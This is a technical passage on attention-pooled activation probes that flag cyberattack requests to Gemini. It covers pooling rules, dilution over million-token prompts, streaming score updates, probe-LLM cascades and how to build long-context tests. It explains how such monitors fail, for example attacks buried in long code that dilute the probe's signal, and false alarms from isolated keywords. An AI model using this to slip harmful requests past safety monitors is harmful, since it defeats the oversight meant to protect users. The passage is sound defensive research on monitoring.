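Some of the difference between probes came from the optimiser. The eight-head probes beat every mean probe trained with AdamW, but only most of those trained with LBFGS. A comparison that trains every probe in the way that suits attention probes will therefore overstate their advantage. Kramár and colleagues saw a much larger effect on 12 short-text datasets with Gemma-2 9B. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression reached 0.944. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes, but part of it may come from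 pooling, because the logistic regression used only the last token.

On the Neurons in a Haystack datasets, last-token probes generally beat mean probes. Even one-head attention probes did better than mean probes, but eight-head probes showed no clear gain over last-token probes, and the results were noisy.

The "haystack" in the name is the model's neurons, not a long document searched for a short passage. Gurnee and colleagues used texts of 24 to 1,024 tokens, mostly 128 or 512. EleutherAI kept only the datasets with one label per text, which appear to be those with texts of 24, 128 or 512 tokens.

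Several of these datasets also put the answer at the end. In the 24-token texts, the probe has to tell whether the final two words are a phrase such as "social security" or a similar pair that shares one of the words. The 128-token texts end in a person's name, and the label is a fact about that person, such as their occupation. The last token is an obvious place to read in both cases, so an attention probe has little room to improve on a probe that reads only that token. EleutherAI gives no lengths for the MOSAIC texts, but most of those datasets consist of short items, so none of these results is evidence about long inputs.

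### How widely the heads spread their attention

EleutherAI also measured the entropy of the attention weights, −Σ_j β_j ln β_j, and divided it by ln n, the entropy of uniform weights over the same text. A probe that puts all its weight on one token has a ratio of 0, and a mean probe has a ratio of 1. The weights in the "please wipe their server" example have an entropy of 0.95, and ln 4 is 1.39, so the ratio is 0.68.

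The ratio varied a lot between datasets and generally rose with the number of heads. This may mean that with several heads, no single head has to isolate the decisive tokens. But every query started at zero, which gives a ratio of 1, and trained for only 500 steps. With more heads, the loss may become low before any single query has moved far from zero. A fairly selective head can also have a high ratio. For example, attending equally to 50 tokens out of 512 and ignoring the rest gives a ratio of 0.63.

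### Choosing the number of heads and the layers before them

Each extra head adds 8,192 trained values in a model whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers, but the probe can then keep different kinds of evidence separate. In the jammer example, the words about research took attention away from "jammer" because all the words shared one softmax. A second head could have kept its attention on "jammer", with the probe's output based on the sum of the two heads. Nobody appears to have tested whether this explains the gains from extra heads.

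Kramár and colleagues put a small neural network before the attention step. It has two layers of width 100 and processes each token separately, turning x_j into a shorter vector y_j. The heads then compute u_h · y_j and w_h · y_j. The network lets a score depend on combinations of features, such as a mention of malware together with a request for instructions, whereas a single dot product can only add up each feature's contribution. The shorter vectors also reduce the number of weights each head needs. With a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the network has about 420,000 weights, and each head adds only 200.

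On the 12 short-text datasets, this design had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for the last-token logistic regression. On one of them, a set of everyday moral judgements, it scored 0.94, while the simpler attention probe used by Kantamneni and colleagues scored 0.86. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the added network may explain this improvement.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) gives pseudocode for a more elaborate version, which rescales each activation vector to a standard size, then multiplies it by a key matrix and a value matrix, as an attention head in a language model does. It also puts vectors from layers 20 and 30 in one list, so each token has two entries, and a single softmax divides the attention weight among all the entries.

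The rescaling can matter because, without it, a token with an unusually large vector would tend to get an extreme score. For a fixed query q, a plain query vector could produce the same scores without the key matrix, since q · (W_K x_j) equals (W_Kᵀ q) · x_j. The matrix can still affect training.

### Position bias on longer texts

A position bias can ruin a probe on texts longer than those it was trained on. Suppose training on 500-token texts produces a slope of c = 0.001. If all tokens have equal content scores, the last token gets about 1.65 times the weight of the first, which makes little difference. In a million-token text with equal content scores, the same slope gives the last 7,000 tokens 99.9% of the weight. A request 100,000 tokens from the end would need a content score 100 higher than the final token's to match its weight. Without the position bias, a 200-token passage in a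 text that long would need content scores only 8.5 higher than the other tokens' to overcome dilution and get half the weight.

Training on short texts does little to prevent such a slope, because the slope does almost no harm there. It may even help slightly if the important words tend to come late. McKenzie and colleagues, Kramár and colleagues, and Sarfati and colleagues all leave out the position bias, which seems safer for a long text that could contain a harmful request anywhere. Another option is to use the relative position, c·j/n, so that the total effect stays the same at every length.

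### Initial values, weight decay and training data

EleutherAI initializes the queries to zero and the value vectors randomly. The zero queries make each head begin as a mean probe, so no token has an arbitrary advantage. The random value vectors make the heads differ, because heads that started out identical would get identical updates and stay identical.

The way a head's output responds to its query shows what happens next:

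∂A/∂u = Σ_j β_j (w · x_j − A) x_j

To raise the output on a positive example, an update moves the query towards tokens whose values are above the current average and away from those below it. Each token's influence on the update is proportional to its current weight β_j. With uniform weights, a 200-token passage in a million-token text has only 0.02% of the total weight, so a probe trained only on such texts probably learns to find the passage slowly at first.

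Weight decay pulls the query towards zero, which moves the probe towards mean pooling. This helps when there are few examples, but makes it harder for the probe to learn the large score margins that long texts require. EleutherAI tried strengths of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, while Kramár and colleagues used 0.003. A strength chosen on short validation texts could easily be too high for long ones.

An unbalanced training set can also skew a probe towards the more common kind of text. Gurnee and colleagues corrected for this in their linear probes by giving the rarer class more weight. Kramár and colleagues used only part of their cybersecurity and multi-turn data to balance the training set for their attention probes and other probe designs.

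*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compared last-token, mean and attention pooling for deception, high-stakes conversations and sycophancy, and found that no method was best for all three tasks. It also excluded the chat format's marker tokens from the high-stakes data. These made up 53% of the tokens in a training text and were identical in both classes, so they diluted the pooled signal. An attention probe could learn to give them no weight, but it would need some of its training data to learn this.

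### Training several probes and keeping one

Probes trained from different random starting values can differ noticeably, so researchers usually train more than one. McKenzie and colleagues trained three for each pooling method. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* averages the scores of three attention probes, which avoids the need for extra data to choose between them.

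Kramár and colleagues trained 100 probes of each design and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. This reduced the weighted test error by an average of 0.008 across designs, compared with keeping the probe with the median validation loss, but the median reduction was only 0.003. Changing the design mattered more, as the error was 0.064 for a typical linear mean probe and 0.025 for a typical probe of the best design. The probe they picked often did much worse on the test data than the best of the 100, so their validation data did not reliably identify the best probe. Their validation set also contained no very long prompts, although the test set did.

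### Updating the score as a text grows

A probe that monitors a model while it writes needs a new score after every token. Recomputing the softmax from the start each time would take about 500 billion weight calculations by the end of a million-token text. Kramár and colleagues show how to get each new score with a single update instead. This works because later tokens don't change the vectors of earlier ones and the probe's query stays the same.

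For one head, let s_j be the score of token j and v_j = w · x_j its value. After n tokens, the sum of the unnormalised weights is Z_n = Σ_{j≤n} exp(s_j), and the head's output is

A_n = (Σ_{j≤n} exp(s_j) v_j) / Z_n

so the sum in the numerator equals Z_n A_n. A new token adds exp(s_{n+1}) to the denominator and exp(s_{n+1}) v_{n+1} to the numerator:

Z_{n+1} = Z_n + exp(s_{n+1})

A_{n+1} = (Z_n A_n + exp(s_{n+1}) v_{n+1}) / Z_{n+1}

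Let β_{n+1} = exp(s_{n+1}) / Z_{n+1}, the new token's share of the weight. Since Z_n / Z_{n+1} = 1 − β_{n+1}, the second line becomes

A_{n+1} = A_n + β_{n+1} (v_{n+1} − A_n)

The output moves towards the new token's value by a fraction equal to that token's weight. Applied to the four-token example, the update gives:

| After token | Z | New token's β | Output A | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
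| please | 1.00 | 1.000 | −2.00 | 0.05 |
| wipe | 21.09 | 0.953 | 2.76 | 0.85 |
| their | 23.80 | 0.114 | 2.33 | 0.79 |
| server | 31.19 | 0.237 | 2.25 | 0.78 |

The final output matches that of the full softmax. The probe has to store only two numbers per head, Z and A, however long the text becomes.

In practice, Z can grow too large for the computer to store. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(s) overflows once s passes about 88, which a position bias of 0.001 per token would reach within 90,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues therefore store the logarithm ℓ_n = ln Z_n. With m as the larger of ℓ_n and s_{n+1}, the update is

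ℓ_{n+1} = m + ln(exp(ℓ_n − m) + exp(s_{n+1} − m))

β_{n+1} = exp(s_{n+1} − ℓ_{n+1})

Neither exponential in the first line can exceed one, so nothing overflows. This scheme works with a position bias of c·j, because a token's position never changes, but not with c·j/n, because each new token increases n and so changes the scores of all earlier tokens.

Because Z rises with each update, a harmful token with the same score moves an attention probe's output far less after 100,000 tokens than after 100. The result can also depend on when someone checks it. With a threshold of 0.8, the probe in the example would raise an alarm after "wipe" but not at the end of the text. A threshold chosen on complete texts may therefore give a different false positive rate when the monitor applies it after every token.

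## Scoring inputs of up to a million tokens

Training an attention probe on short texts does little to produce the wide score margin that a million-token text requires. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most direct published test of whether a different pooling rule can make up for this. They trained probes on short prompts and applied them to prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. All of these probes read the residual stream at a layer halfway through the model and pool it with their own trained weights. They don't read the outputs of the model's own attention heads, so the results are not evidence about probes that do.

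### The task and the prompts

The probes flag messages that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, for help with cyberattacks. They score only the user's input. The task is hard because an attacker's request can look much like a defender's, and both can look like an ordinary programming question.

The training set had 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 conversations that build up to an attack over several turns. The thresholds also came from short prompts, so neither the training nor the calibration of most of these probes took length into account. To make long harmless prompts, the researchers took ordinary coding requests, had Gemini name GitHub repositories with related content, and put the code before or after the request until the prompt was close to Gemini's limit. They made long attack prompts in a similar way.

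The long prompts have a weakness as a test. If Gemini chose repositories related to the harmful requests, the code around an attack may often have been security software, while the code around a harmless request was probably ordinary. A probe could then catch some attacks by reacting to the surrounding code. The test set had no long harmless prompts full of security code, which would have revealed this problem.

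### Pooling rules that resist dilution

In the rules below, v_j is a token's value and s_j its attention score. All of them end by taking a maximum.

**Moving average.** An exponential moving average (EMA) probe updates a running score at each token:

E_0 = 0

E_j = α v_j + (1 − α) E_{j−1}

score = max over j of E_j

Kramár and colleagues use α = 0.5 and credit this design to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025). The current token gets half the weight, the previous one a quarter, and so on, which gives the last seven tokens 99% of the total. They train the probe as an ordinary mean probe and apply the moving average only when they use the trained probe.

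**MultiMax.** Each of the probe's heads keeps its highest value, and the probe adds these up:

score = Σ_h max over j of v_hj

The heads can take their maxima from different tokens, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens apart.

**Maximum of rolling attention-weighted means.** The probe applies softmax attention within a short window and keeps the best window. For one head and windows of w tokens,

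R_t = Σ_{j=t−w+1}^{t} exp(s_j) v_j / Σ_{j=t−w+1}^{t} exp(s_j)

score = max over t of R_t

The default is ten heads and a window of ten tokens. Each token competes for attention weight with only nine others, so the margin it needs no longer grows with the length of the text. McKenzie and colleagues had tried a simpler version on short conversations, using plain averages over 40 tokens.

**AlphaEvolve designs.** AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, tests the new versions and builds on the best ones. Kramár and colleagues started it from an attention probe and let it try about 2,500 designs. An early result was MultiMax with a trained weight a_h for each head:

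score = Σ_h a_h max over j of v_hj

The final design multiplies each value by a gate, a positive number that also depends on the token:

g_hj = (p_h · y_j) × ln(1 + exp(r_h · y_j))

Here y_j is the token's vector after it passes through a small neural network, and p_h and r_h are trained vectors. For each head, the probe keeps the maximum of g_hj over all tokens and the negative of its minimum, then combines these values using trained output weights. Penalties during training keep the weights small and the heads different from one another.

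To compare the rules, take eight tokens with one head and a window of three. Token 2 is a harmless keyword in a code comment, and tokens 5 to 7 are a malicious request. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value v_j | −1 | 4 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| exp(s_j) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The window that covers the request scores (4 × 2 + 4 × 3 + 4 × 2) / 12 = 2.33, and the best window around the keyword scores (−1 + 2 × 4 − 1) / 4 = 1.5. The next table adds 1,000 filler tokens at the end, each with a value of −1 and exp(s_j) = 1, and then also replaces the request with filler. For the AlphaEvolve designs, it treats the values as already gated and gives the maximum a weight of 0.5. In the final design, it also gives the negated minimum a weight of 0.2.

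| Rule | Eight tokens | With 1,000 filler tokens | The same, without the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.875 | −0.985 | −0.995 |
| Attention probe | 1.78 | −0.951 | −0.990 |
| Moving average | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| MultiMax | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Rolling attention | 2.33 | 2.33 | 1.50 |
| AlphaEvolve, early | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| AlphaEvolve, final | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

With the mean and the attention probe, the filler dilutes the request until it has almost no effect on the score. MultiMax and the AlphaEvolve designs still give a high score, but here it comes from the keyword and stays the same without the request. The rolling probe separates the two long texts best because the tokens around the keyword lower the score of the keyword's window. Real probes have more heads, and one of them might well ignore the keyword, so the example exaggerates MultiMax's problem.

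### Errors on the long prompts

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long texts too | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Attention probe, maximum taken at test time | 0.0% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
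| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Rolling attention, 20 heads | 5.19% | 1.0% | 2.74% |
| Rolling attention, MultiMax at test time | 1.73% | 1.85% | 2.50% |
| AlphaEvolve, early | 7.79% | 1.11% | 2.87% |
| AlphaEvolve, final | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
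| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt | 13.42% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a prompt | 55.41% | 0.2% | 3.71% |

In Kramár and colleagues' table, the ordinary attention probe missed most of the long attacks and flagged none of the harmless prompts. They write that its softmax weighting "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", but this looks like a slip, since overtriggering means flagging harmless prompts. They also say that MultiMax prevents dilution, and dilution in the ordinary probe would explain the missed attacks.

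Pooling must account for many of the misses. The researchers put harmful requests in three places and report one error rate for all of them. If a third of the prompts began with the request, the attention probe must have missed at least 64% of those, even if it missed every attack in the other two positions. The later code can't have changed the vectors of a request at the start, and the probe missed only about 10% of short attacks.

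The false alarm rate of the max-based probes depends heavily on how they were trained. A probe trained with softmax attention but switched to the maximum value at test time flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts. Training with the maximum from the start reduced this to 7.76%. This is probably because an attention probe can leave a high value on a harmless token if it gives that token little attention weight, and taking the maximum ignores that weight. The moving-average probe, which has a similar mismatch between training and use, flagged 13.55%.

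Adding heads to MultiMax raised its false alarm rate from 7.76% to 82.14%. Each extra head adds another chance of a high value somewhere in a million tokens, and the probe sums these values. But results for several of the probes that use MultiMax at test time varied widely between training runs, so the 82.14% may partly reflect a bad run. The rolling probe's false alarm rate didn't rise with 20 heads.

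The selected rolling probe had low error rates, equivalent to 7 misses among 231 attacks (95% interval roughly 1.5% to 6%) and 10 false alarms among 812 harmless prompts (roughly 0.7% to 2.3%). The attention probe missed 203 of the attacks, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The differences among the best probes could easily be due to chance, since the final AlphaEvolve design missed only four more attacks than the selected probe.

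Every rate for long attacks except one is a whole number divided by 231, but 231 doesn't appear in the paper's list of dataset sizes. An appendix lists 1,718 long attacks in the test set, then describes a filter that removed 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because they matched training data, leaving 436. If each harmful request appeared once in each of the three positions, the 231 prompts would contain only 77 different requests, and the true uncertainty would be larger than these intervals suggest.

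### How the overall error weighs mistakes

The last column of the results table combines nine test sets. Five contain attacks, two contain harmless questions about security and two contain ordinary traffic. With M for the average miss rate on the attacks, H for the average false positive rate on the security questions and O for the average false positive rate on ordinary traffic, the published scores fit

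overall error = (5M + 2H + 50O) / 57

For the selected probe, M is 16.5%, H is 9.1% and O is 0.97%, which gives about 2.6%.

Long attacks make up only one fifty-seventh of the overall error. The attention probe missed 87.88% of them, which added 1.54 percentage points to its overall error. Each percentage point of false alarms on long ordinary prompts adds 0.44 points, as much as missing another 25% of the long attacks. If the attention probe had missed only 3.03% of long attacks, with its other errors unchanged, its overall error would have been 2.04%, matching the lowest in the table.

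Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the thresholds chosen under the lower weight let too many attacks through. Under the original weights, the attention probe's overall error was 0.94%, close to the best probe's 0.87%, even though it missed 92% of long attacks. The selected probe missed 9.96% and had a false-positive rate of 0.37%. The separate error rates therefore show the advantage of the new designs much more clearly than the overall score does.

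The researchers also write that the rolling probe with MultiMax pooling at test time outperforms all the language models, but in their main table its error is 2.50%, higher than Flash's or Pro's. It missed only 4 long attacks, though, compared with 14 for Flash and 31 for Pro.

### Training on long texts

An attention probe can work on a million tokens if its training data include texts that long. A probe trained this way missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of harmless long prompts, so the design can learn a wide enough margin between the two.

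This training cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit into the processors' memory. The researchers had to keep moving data in and out, use smaller batches and alternate between datasets to keep the mix steady. A custom loading system raised processor utilization about fivefold.

A 22-fold increase may be manageable for one small probe, but it matters more when researchers try 100 starting values or thousands of designs. The rolling probe came close to the long-trained attention probe without this increase. The exact gap is uncertain because the long-trained probe's rates don't correspond to whole numbers out of 231 attacks or 812 harmless prompts, so the researchers apparently tested it on a different set.

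The AlphaEvolve result is a less clear example of learning from short texts alone, because the search used errors on long attacks to decide which designs to develop further, even though each candidate trained on short prompts. The selected rolling probe did not come from such a search, but its inventors had already seen that taking maxima helped on long prompts.

### Choosing among 100 training runs

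Because the researchers kept only the best of 100 training runs for each design, luck could affect the comparison. They estimated how much with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples existing results:

1. Draw a new set of runs from a design's 100, each with its validation error and test error.
2. Pick the run with the lowest validation error and note its test error.
3. Do the same for a second design, and record which test error is lower.
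4. Repeat many times and count how often each design wins.

The selected probe beat the attention probe in more than 99.6% of the resamples and the mean probe in all of them. It beat the final AlphaEvolve design in only 51%.

This method accounts for chance variation in training but not in the choice of test prompts. Similarly, the paper's error bars for probes show only variation between training runs, while those for language models show uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts. The probes' bars are already wide, but they are probably still too narrow for comparing the two, because they should include both sources of error.

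Of the 100 attention-probe runs, the one with the lowest validation error had a test error of 3.5%, but the one that did best on the test set had 1.8%. Missing 88% of long attacks would alone add about 1.5 points, so the best run almost certainly caught most of them. Training on short texts therefore sometimes produces a wide enough margin by luck. A modest set of long validation prompts might have let the researchers identify the best run.

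### Attacks that aren't hidden in code

The rolling probe does worse when harmful intent emerges over a conversation. It missed 26.25% of the attacks that escalated over several turns and flagged 11.48% of similar harmless conversations. The moving-average probe missed only 5.41% of these attacks but flagged 75.41% of the harmless conversations. A ten-token window can't combine evidence from different turns, except where the model has moved that evidence into the later tokens' vectors. The small number of training conversations may also have hurt performance.

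He and colleagues included the rolling probe in their tests on conversations about biological and chemical weapons, which were far shorter than the long Gemini prompts. They compared it with a sliding-window mean probe, which averages the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens, and with their own top-K rule, which takes the average of the eight highest-scoring windows. The figures are AUROCs on chemistry, restricted to low false positive rates:

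| Probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 70.1% | 68.0% | 72.4% |
| Sliding-window mean | 78.9% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| Top-K windows | 81.0% | 75.5% | 77.6% |

The rolling probe scored between 93% and 97% on one of the two biology test sets. On the other, it scored only 19.6% with Llama, compared with 68.3% for the top-K rule with an added penalty on uneven scores in harmless texts.

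He and colleagues argue that maximum and softmax pooling react to isolated technical words, and that requiring several windows to agree avoids this. Their results fit this explanation, but one extreme token can still raise the scores of all eight top windows, because the windows overlap and each token belongs to as many as 16 of them. He and colleagues also report that their probe still performs worse on long, harmless conversations full of technical terms.

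This test differs from the Gemini test in that the formula in He and colleagues has one attention head instead of ten, and their chemistry probes read MLP outputs at every layer instead of the residual stream at one. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume the rolling probe is best for other subjects. Kramár and colleagues themselves found no advantage for the maximum on their 12 short-text datasets, where the versions with MultiMax pooling had a median AUROC of 0.969, slightly below the attention probe's 0.975.

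All the evidence at a million tokens comes from one company's model, one kind of misuse and prompts assembled by a program. People who paste in a real code base may split a request across files or mix it with legitimate work, and the test prompts included neither case. Every classifier in the study also remained vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one of the researchers behind the Gemini probes recommends using a language model instead of a probe for most classification tasks, with exceptions that include cases where efficiency matters. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models they tested.

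A cascade combines the probe with the language model. It clears a prompt if the probe's score is at or below a lower threshold τ₁ and flags it if the score is at or above an upper threshold τ₂. For scores in between, it sends the prompt to the language model and uses its answer.

A cascade can make fewer errors than either of its parts. Suppose six prompts have these labels, in order of rising probe score:

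| Prompt | Correct label | Language model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Harmless | Harmless |
| B | Harmless | Harmful |
| C | Harmful | Harmful |
| D | Harmless | Harmless |
| E | Harmful | Harmless |
| F | Harmful | Harmful |

The language model alone gets B and E wrong. The probe alone makes at least one mistake with any single threshold, because C is harmful and scores below D. But if the probe clears A and B and flags E and F, the language model has to judge only C and D, and it gets both right.

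To find good thresholds, the researchers start by sending every prompt to the language model and then let the probe take over from both ends. Let ℓ_i be 1 if the language model is wrong about prompt i and 0 if it is right, and let c_i be 1 if clearing the prompt would be wrong. (The real calculation uses the error weights instead of ones.) If the probe clears the k lowest-scoring prompts, the number of errors changes by

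L(k) = Σ_{i=1}^{k} (c_i − ℓ_i)

In the example, L(1) = 0, L(2) = −1 and L(3) = 0, so the probe should clear two prompts. The same calculation from the other end shows that it should also flag two. When the number of language-model calls is limited, the method takes whichever steps add the least error per call saved.

With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower overall error than the selected probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues report in one place that the best setting passes 8% of prompts to Flash, and in another that it passes 3%. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. These gains are less certain than the gap between pooling rules on long attacks, because the researchers read the results off curves drawn from the test data and most of the error bars overlap. Google has since used the researchers' findings to deploy misuse probes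 in Gemini.

The researchers don't report the cascade's errors on long prompts separately. If dilution in a long prompt lowers an attack's score below τ₁, the prompt never reaches the language model, so a cascade that starts with an ordinary attention probe could miss most long attacks, however good its second stage is. The share of prompts passed on may also understate how much computation the cascade uses, because checking a single million-token prompt can take as much computation as checking hundreds of short ones.

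The language model can also miss the attack, as Flash-Lite did with more than half of the long ones. *LongGuard* (2026) examines six language models built to detect unsafe content and finds that their attention to a short unsafe passage shrinks as the surrounding text grows from about 250 to 32,000 tokens. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the extra space instead, attention to unsafe content was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so the cause seems to be dilution of the unsafe content rather than length itself. A rolling probe could help because it identifies the highest-scoring window. A cascade could then send the language model only that window and a few thousand tokens around it. This would take far less compute than sending the whole prompt, but it could also cut out context that makes a request harmless.

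## Testing a probe on long texts

It is unclear whether some probes in the Gemini test reacted to the request hidden in the long prompts or to the code around it. A better test places a harmful request and a harmless one in separate copies of the same code, so that any difference in score must come from the request. The design below works for both head-output probes and attention probes.

### Building the test

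Suppose the probe has to flag requests for malware inside code of up to a million tokens.

1. Write 500 pairs of requests. Each pair has a harmful request and a harmless one of about the same length on the same subject, such as encrypting a victim's files and encrypting one's own backups.
2. Put 200 pairs in the training set, 100 in the validation set and 200 in the test set. Divide the code repositories in the same way, so that no repository appears in two sets.
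3. Give each test pair its own code, and cut that code to 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 tokens. Insert each request at the start, in the middle and at the end. This makes 200 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 4,800 test texts.
4. Collect ordinary harmless texts with nothing inserted, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing at each length. Include some security software.
5. Train the probe on whatever lengths the budget allows. Use only validation texts to choose the layer, pooling rule and penalty, and also the head if it is a head-output probe, because choosing on the test set inflates the result.
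6. Fix the threshold before testing. For example, take the lowest one that flags at most 5 of the 1,000 ordinary validation texts at every length.
7. Run the test set once. Report the false negative rate for each length and position, the false positive rate for each length, and the AUROC. Keep the harmless requests separate from the ordinary texts, because false alarms on the former suggest that the probe reacts to the subject rather than the intent.

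The 4,800 texts contain about 1.3 billion tokens and the ordinary texts another 2.2 billion. The million-token versions account for 90% of the total. Limiting the texts to 100,000 tokens each would reduce the total to about 355 million, but the results would provide little evidence about longer inputs.

Step 2 matters because each request appears in 12 versions. A random split of the finished texts, with 80% for training, would put another version of almost every test text in the training set. The probe could then do well by recognising particular requests.

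Researchers who work with naturally occurring texts can't build matched pairs, but they can match lengths afterwards. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) sorts answers into length bins and matches hallucinated with correct answers inside each bin. After matching, a predictor that used only length had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530 for every model and dataset. Matching reduces the sample to between 746 and 2,208 answers in each case.

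### How many texts the test needs

Suppose the probe flags none of the 1,000 ordinary million-token test texts. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, assuming the texts are independent. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

A probe that raises no false alarms on 1,000 texts could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that receives 100,000 long texts a day would get about 300 false alarms daily. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 texts without a false alarm, or 30 billion tokens if every text had the longest length of 1 million tokens.

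The limit is also too low if the texts share sources. If the 1,000 texts came from only 50 repositories, and the probe gave the same result on every text from a given repository, the test would provide only 50 independent observations. With zero false alarms, the limit on the false-alarm rate would then be almost 6%.

The same problem affects the false negative rate. Missing 10 of 200 harmful requests at one length and position gives a rate of 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 9%. Adding the other 11 versions of each request gives 2,400 texts but still only 200 different requests, so the interval shouldn't shrink as if there were 2,400. Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting study has several model answers per question, and it correctly resamples whole questions when calculating an interval. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) acknowledges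 that it couldn't resample whole source documents because its data had no identifiers for them. It is worth storing an identifier for every request and repository from the start.

Using the same requests at every length also makes it easier to tell whether a difference in misses is due to chance. Suppose the probe misses 8 of the 200 requests at 1,000 tokens and 19 at 100,000. Treated as two separate samples, these results are only moderately convincing, because chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. But if we compare each request with itself and find that 12 went from caught to missed and only one from missed to caught, that probability falls to about 0.3%.

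### Errors at each length

A single AUROC for texts of all lengths can be misleading even when both classes have the same mix of lengths. For example, suppose a probe gives a short harmful text a score of 3, a short harmless text 2, a long harmful text 1 and a long harmless text 0. The AUROC is perfect at each length but only 0.75 across all four texts, because the short harmless text scores above the long harmful one. A separate threshold for each length, chosen before the test, would fix the problem.

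*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found a real case of this when it subtracted the activations of one text from those of another that shared the same claim. The difference averaged over all tokens was almost exactly the last-token difference divided by the number of tokens, presumably because the two texts were identical until the end. A difference that scores 6 at the last token therefore averages 0.6 in a 10-token claim and 0.1 in a 60-token one. A threshold that suits one dataset can be badly wrong for another with longer claims.

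Results for the longest texts should be reported separately. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports its detector's AUROC for four length groups, all between 0.955 and 0.980. In the longest tenth, the AUROC was only 0.865, but the average for the longest quarter hid this drop. That tenth had only 31 examples, so the drop could partly be chance, and its texts were only a few hundred characters long.

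Output limits can make it impossible to compare results across answer lengths. On one dataset in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, more than 99% of Llama 2 13B's answers stopped at the 256-token limit, so they could not be usefully grouped by length.

### Baselines

A low error rate on a well-built test still doesn't show that the probe needed the model's activations or an attention head. Running simpler classifiers on the same texts can rule out other explanations for the result.

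| Baseline | What the probe rules out by clearly beating it |
|---|---|
| Classifier on the words alone | The vocabulary gives the label away |
| Same kind of probe on the input embeddings | The model's layers added nothing useful |
| Length-only predictor | The probe mainly measures length |
| Mean probe on the residual stream | Attention adds nothing over simple averaging |
| Prompted language model | The probe's only advantage is its low cost |

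Word classifiers can be surprisingly accurate. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained a Naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words or short word sequences, on the same data as probes for malicious prompts. With single words and word pairs, it was about as accurate as the probes, scoring between 84% and 100%, with most results above 95%. But in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, by McKenzie and colleagues, the best word classifier did significantly worse than the attention probe. The difference probably comes from that paper's filtered training data and outside test sets, which make it less likely that words useful in training will also be useful in testing.

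A test can also use misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes on 220 queries whose wording pointed to the wrong label. The probes had to classify the capabilities each query required in three ways. On Llama-3.1-8B, they got all three right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for two word-based classifiers and one that used sentence embeddings. For the malware probe, misleading texts could include a harmless question about removing ransomware and a harmful request phrased as routine maintenance.

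A model's input embeddings already place "wonderful" and "glorious" close together, whereas a word classifier treats them as unrelated. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained mean-pooled linear probes on Gemma 3 1B to tell positive from negative adjectives. The probe on the input embeddings, before any layer had run, was 100% accurate on adjectives absent from training. When Leung added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive, accuracy at the embeddings fell to chance (50%), but probes on later layers reached 100% by layer 8. Only this second experiment shows that the layers contributed something.

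Tests of a probe should include a separate baseline that uses only length, because length can be a very good predictor. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer, and that simple length statistics often matched or beat more elaborate detectors. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which covers models that interpret chest X-rays, a length-only model predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence, the type of question and the case category raised the AUROC only to 0.858.

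Formatting can also reveal the label. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) uses a classifier with 27 features that ignore content, including document length and the rates of digits, punctuation and line breaks. Such a classifier would be a useful addition for code, where an inserted request might be the only passage without indentation.

Comparison with a mean probe is the most direct test of whether attention helps. The mean probe should use the same layer and have its own optimiser and penalty. A head-output probe should also be compared with a last-token residual-stream probe to check whether isolating one head was worthwhile.

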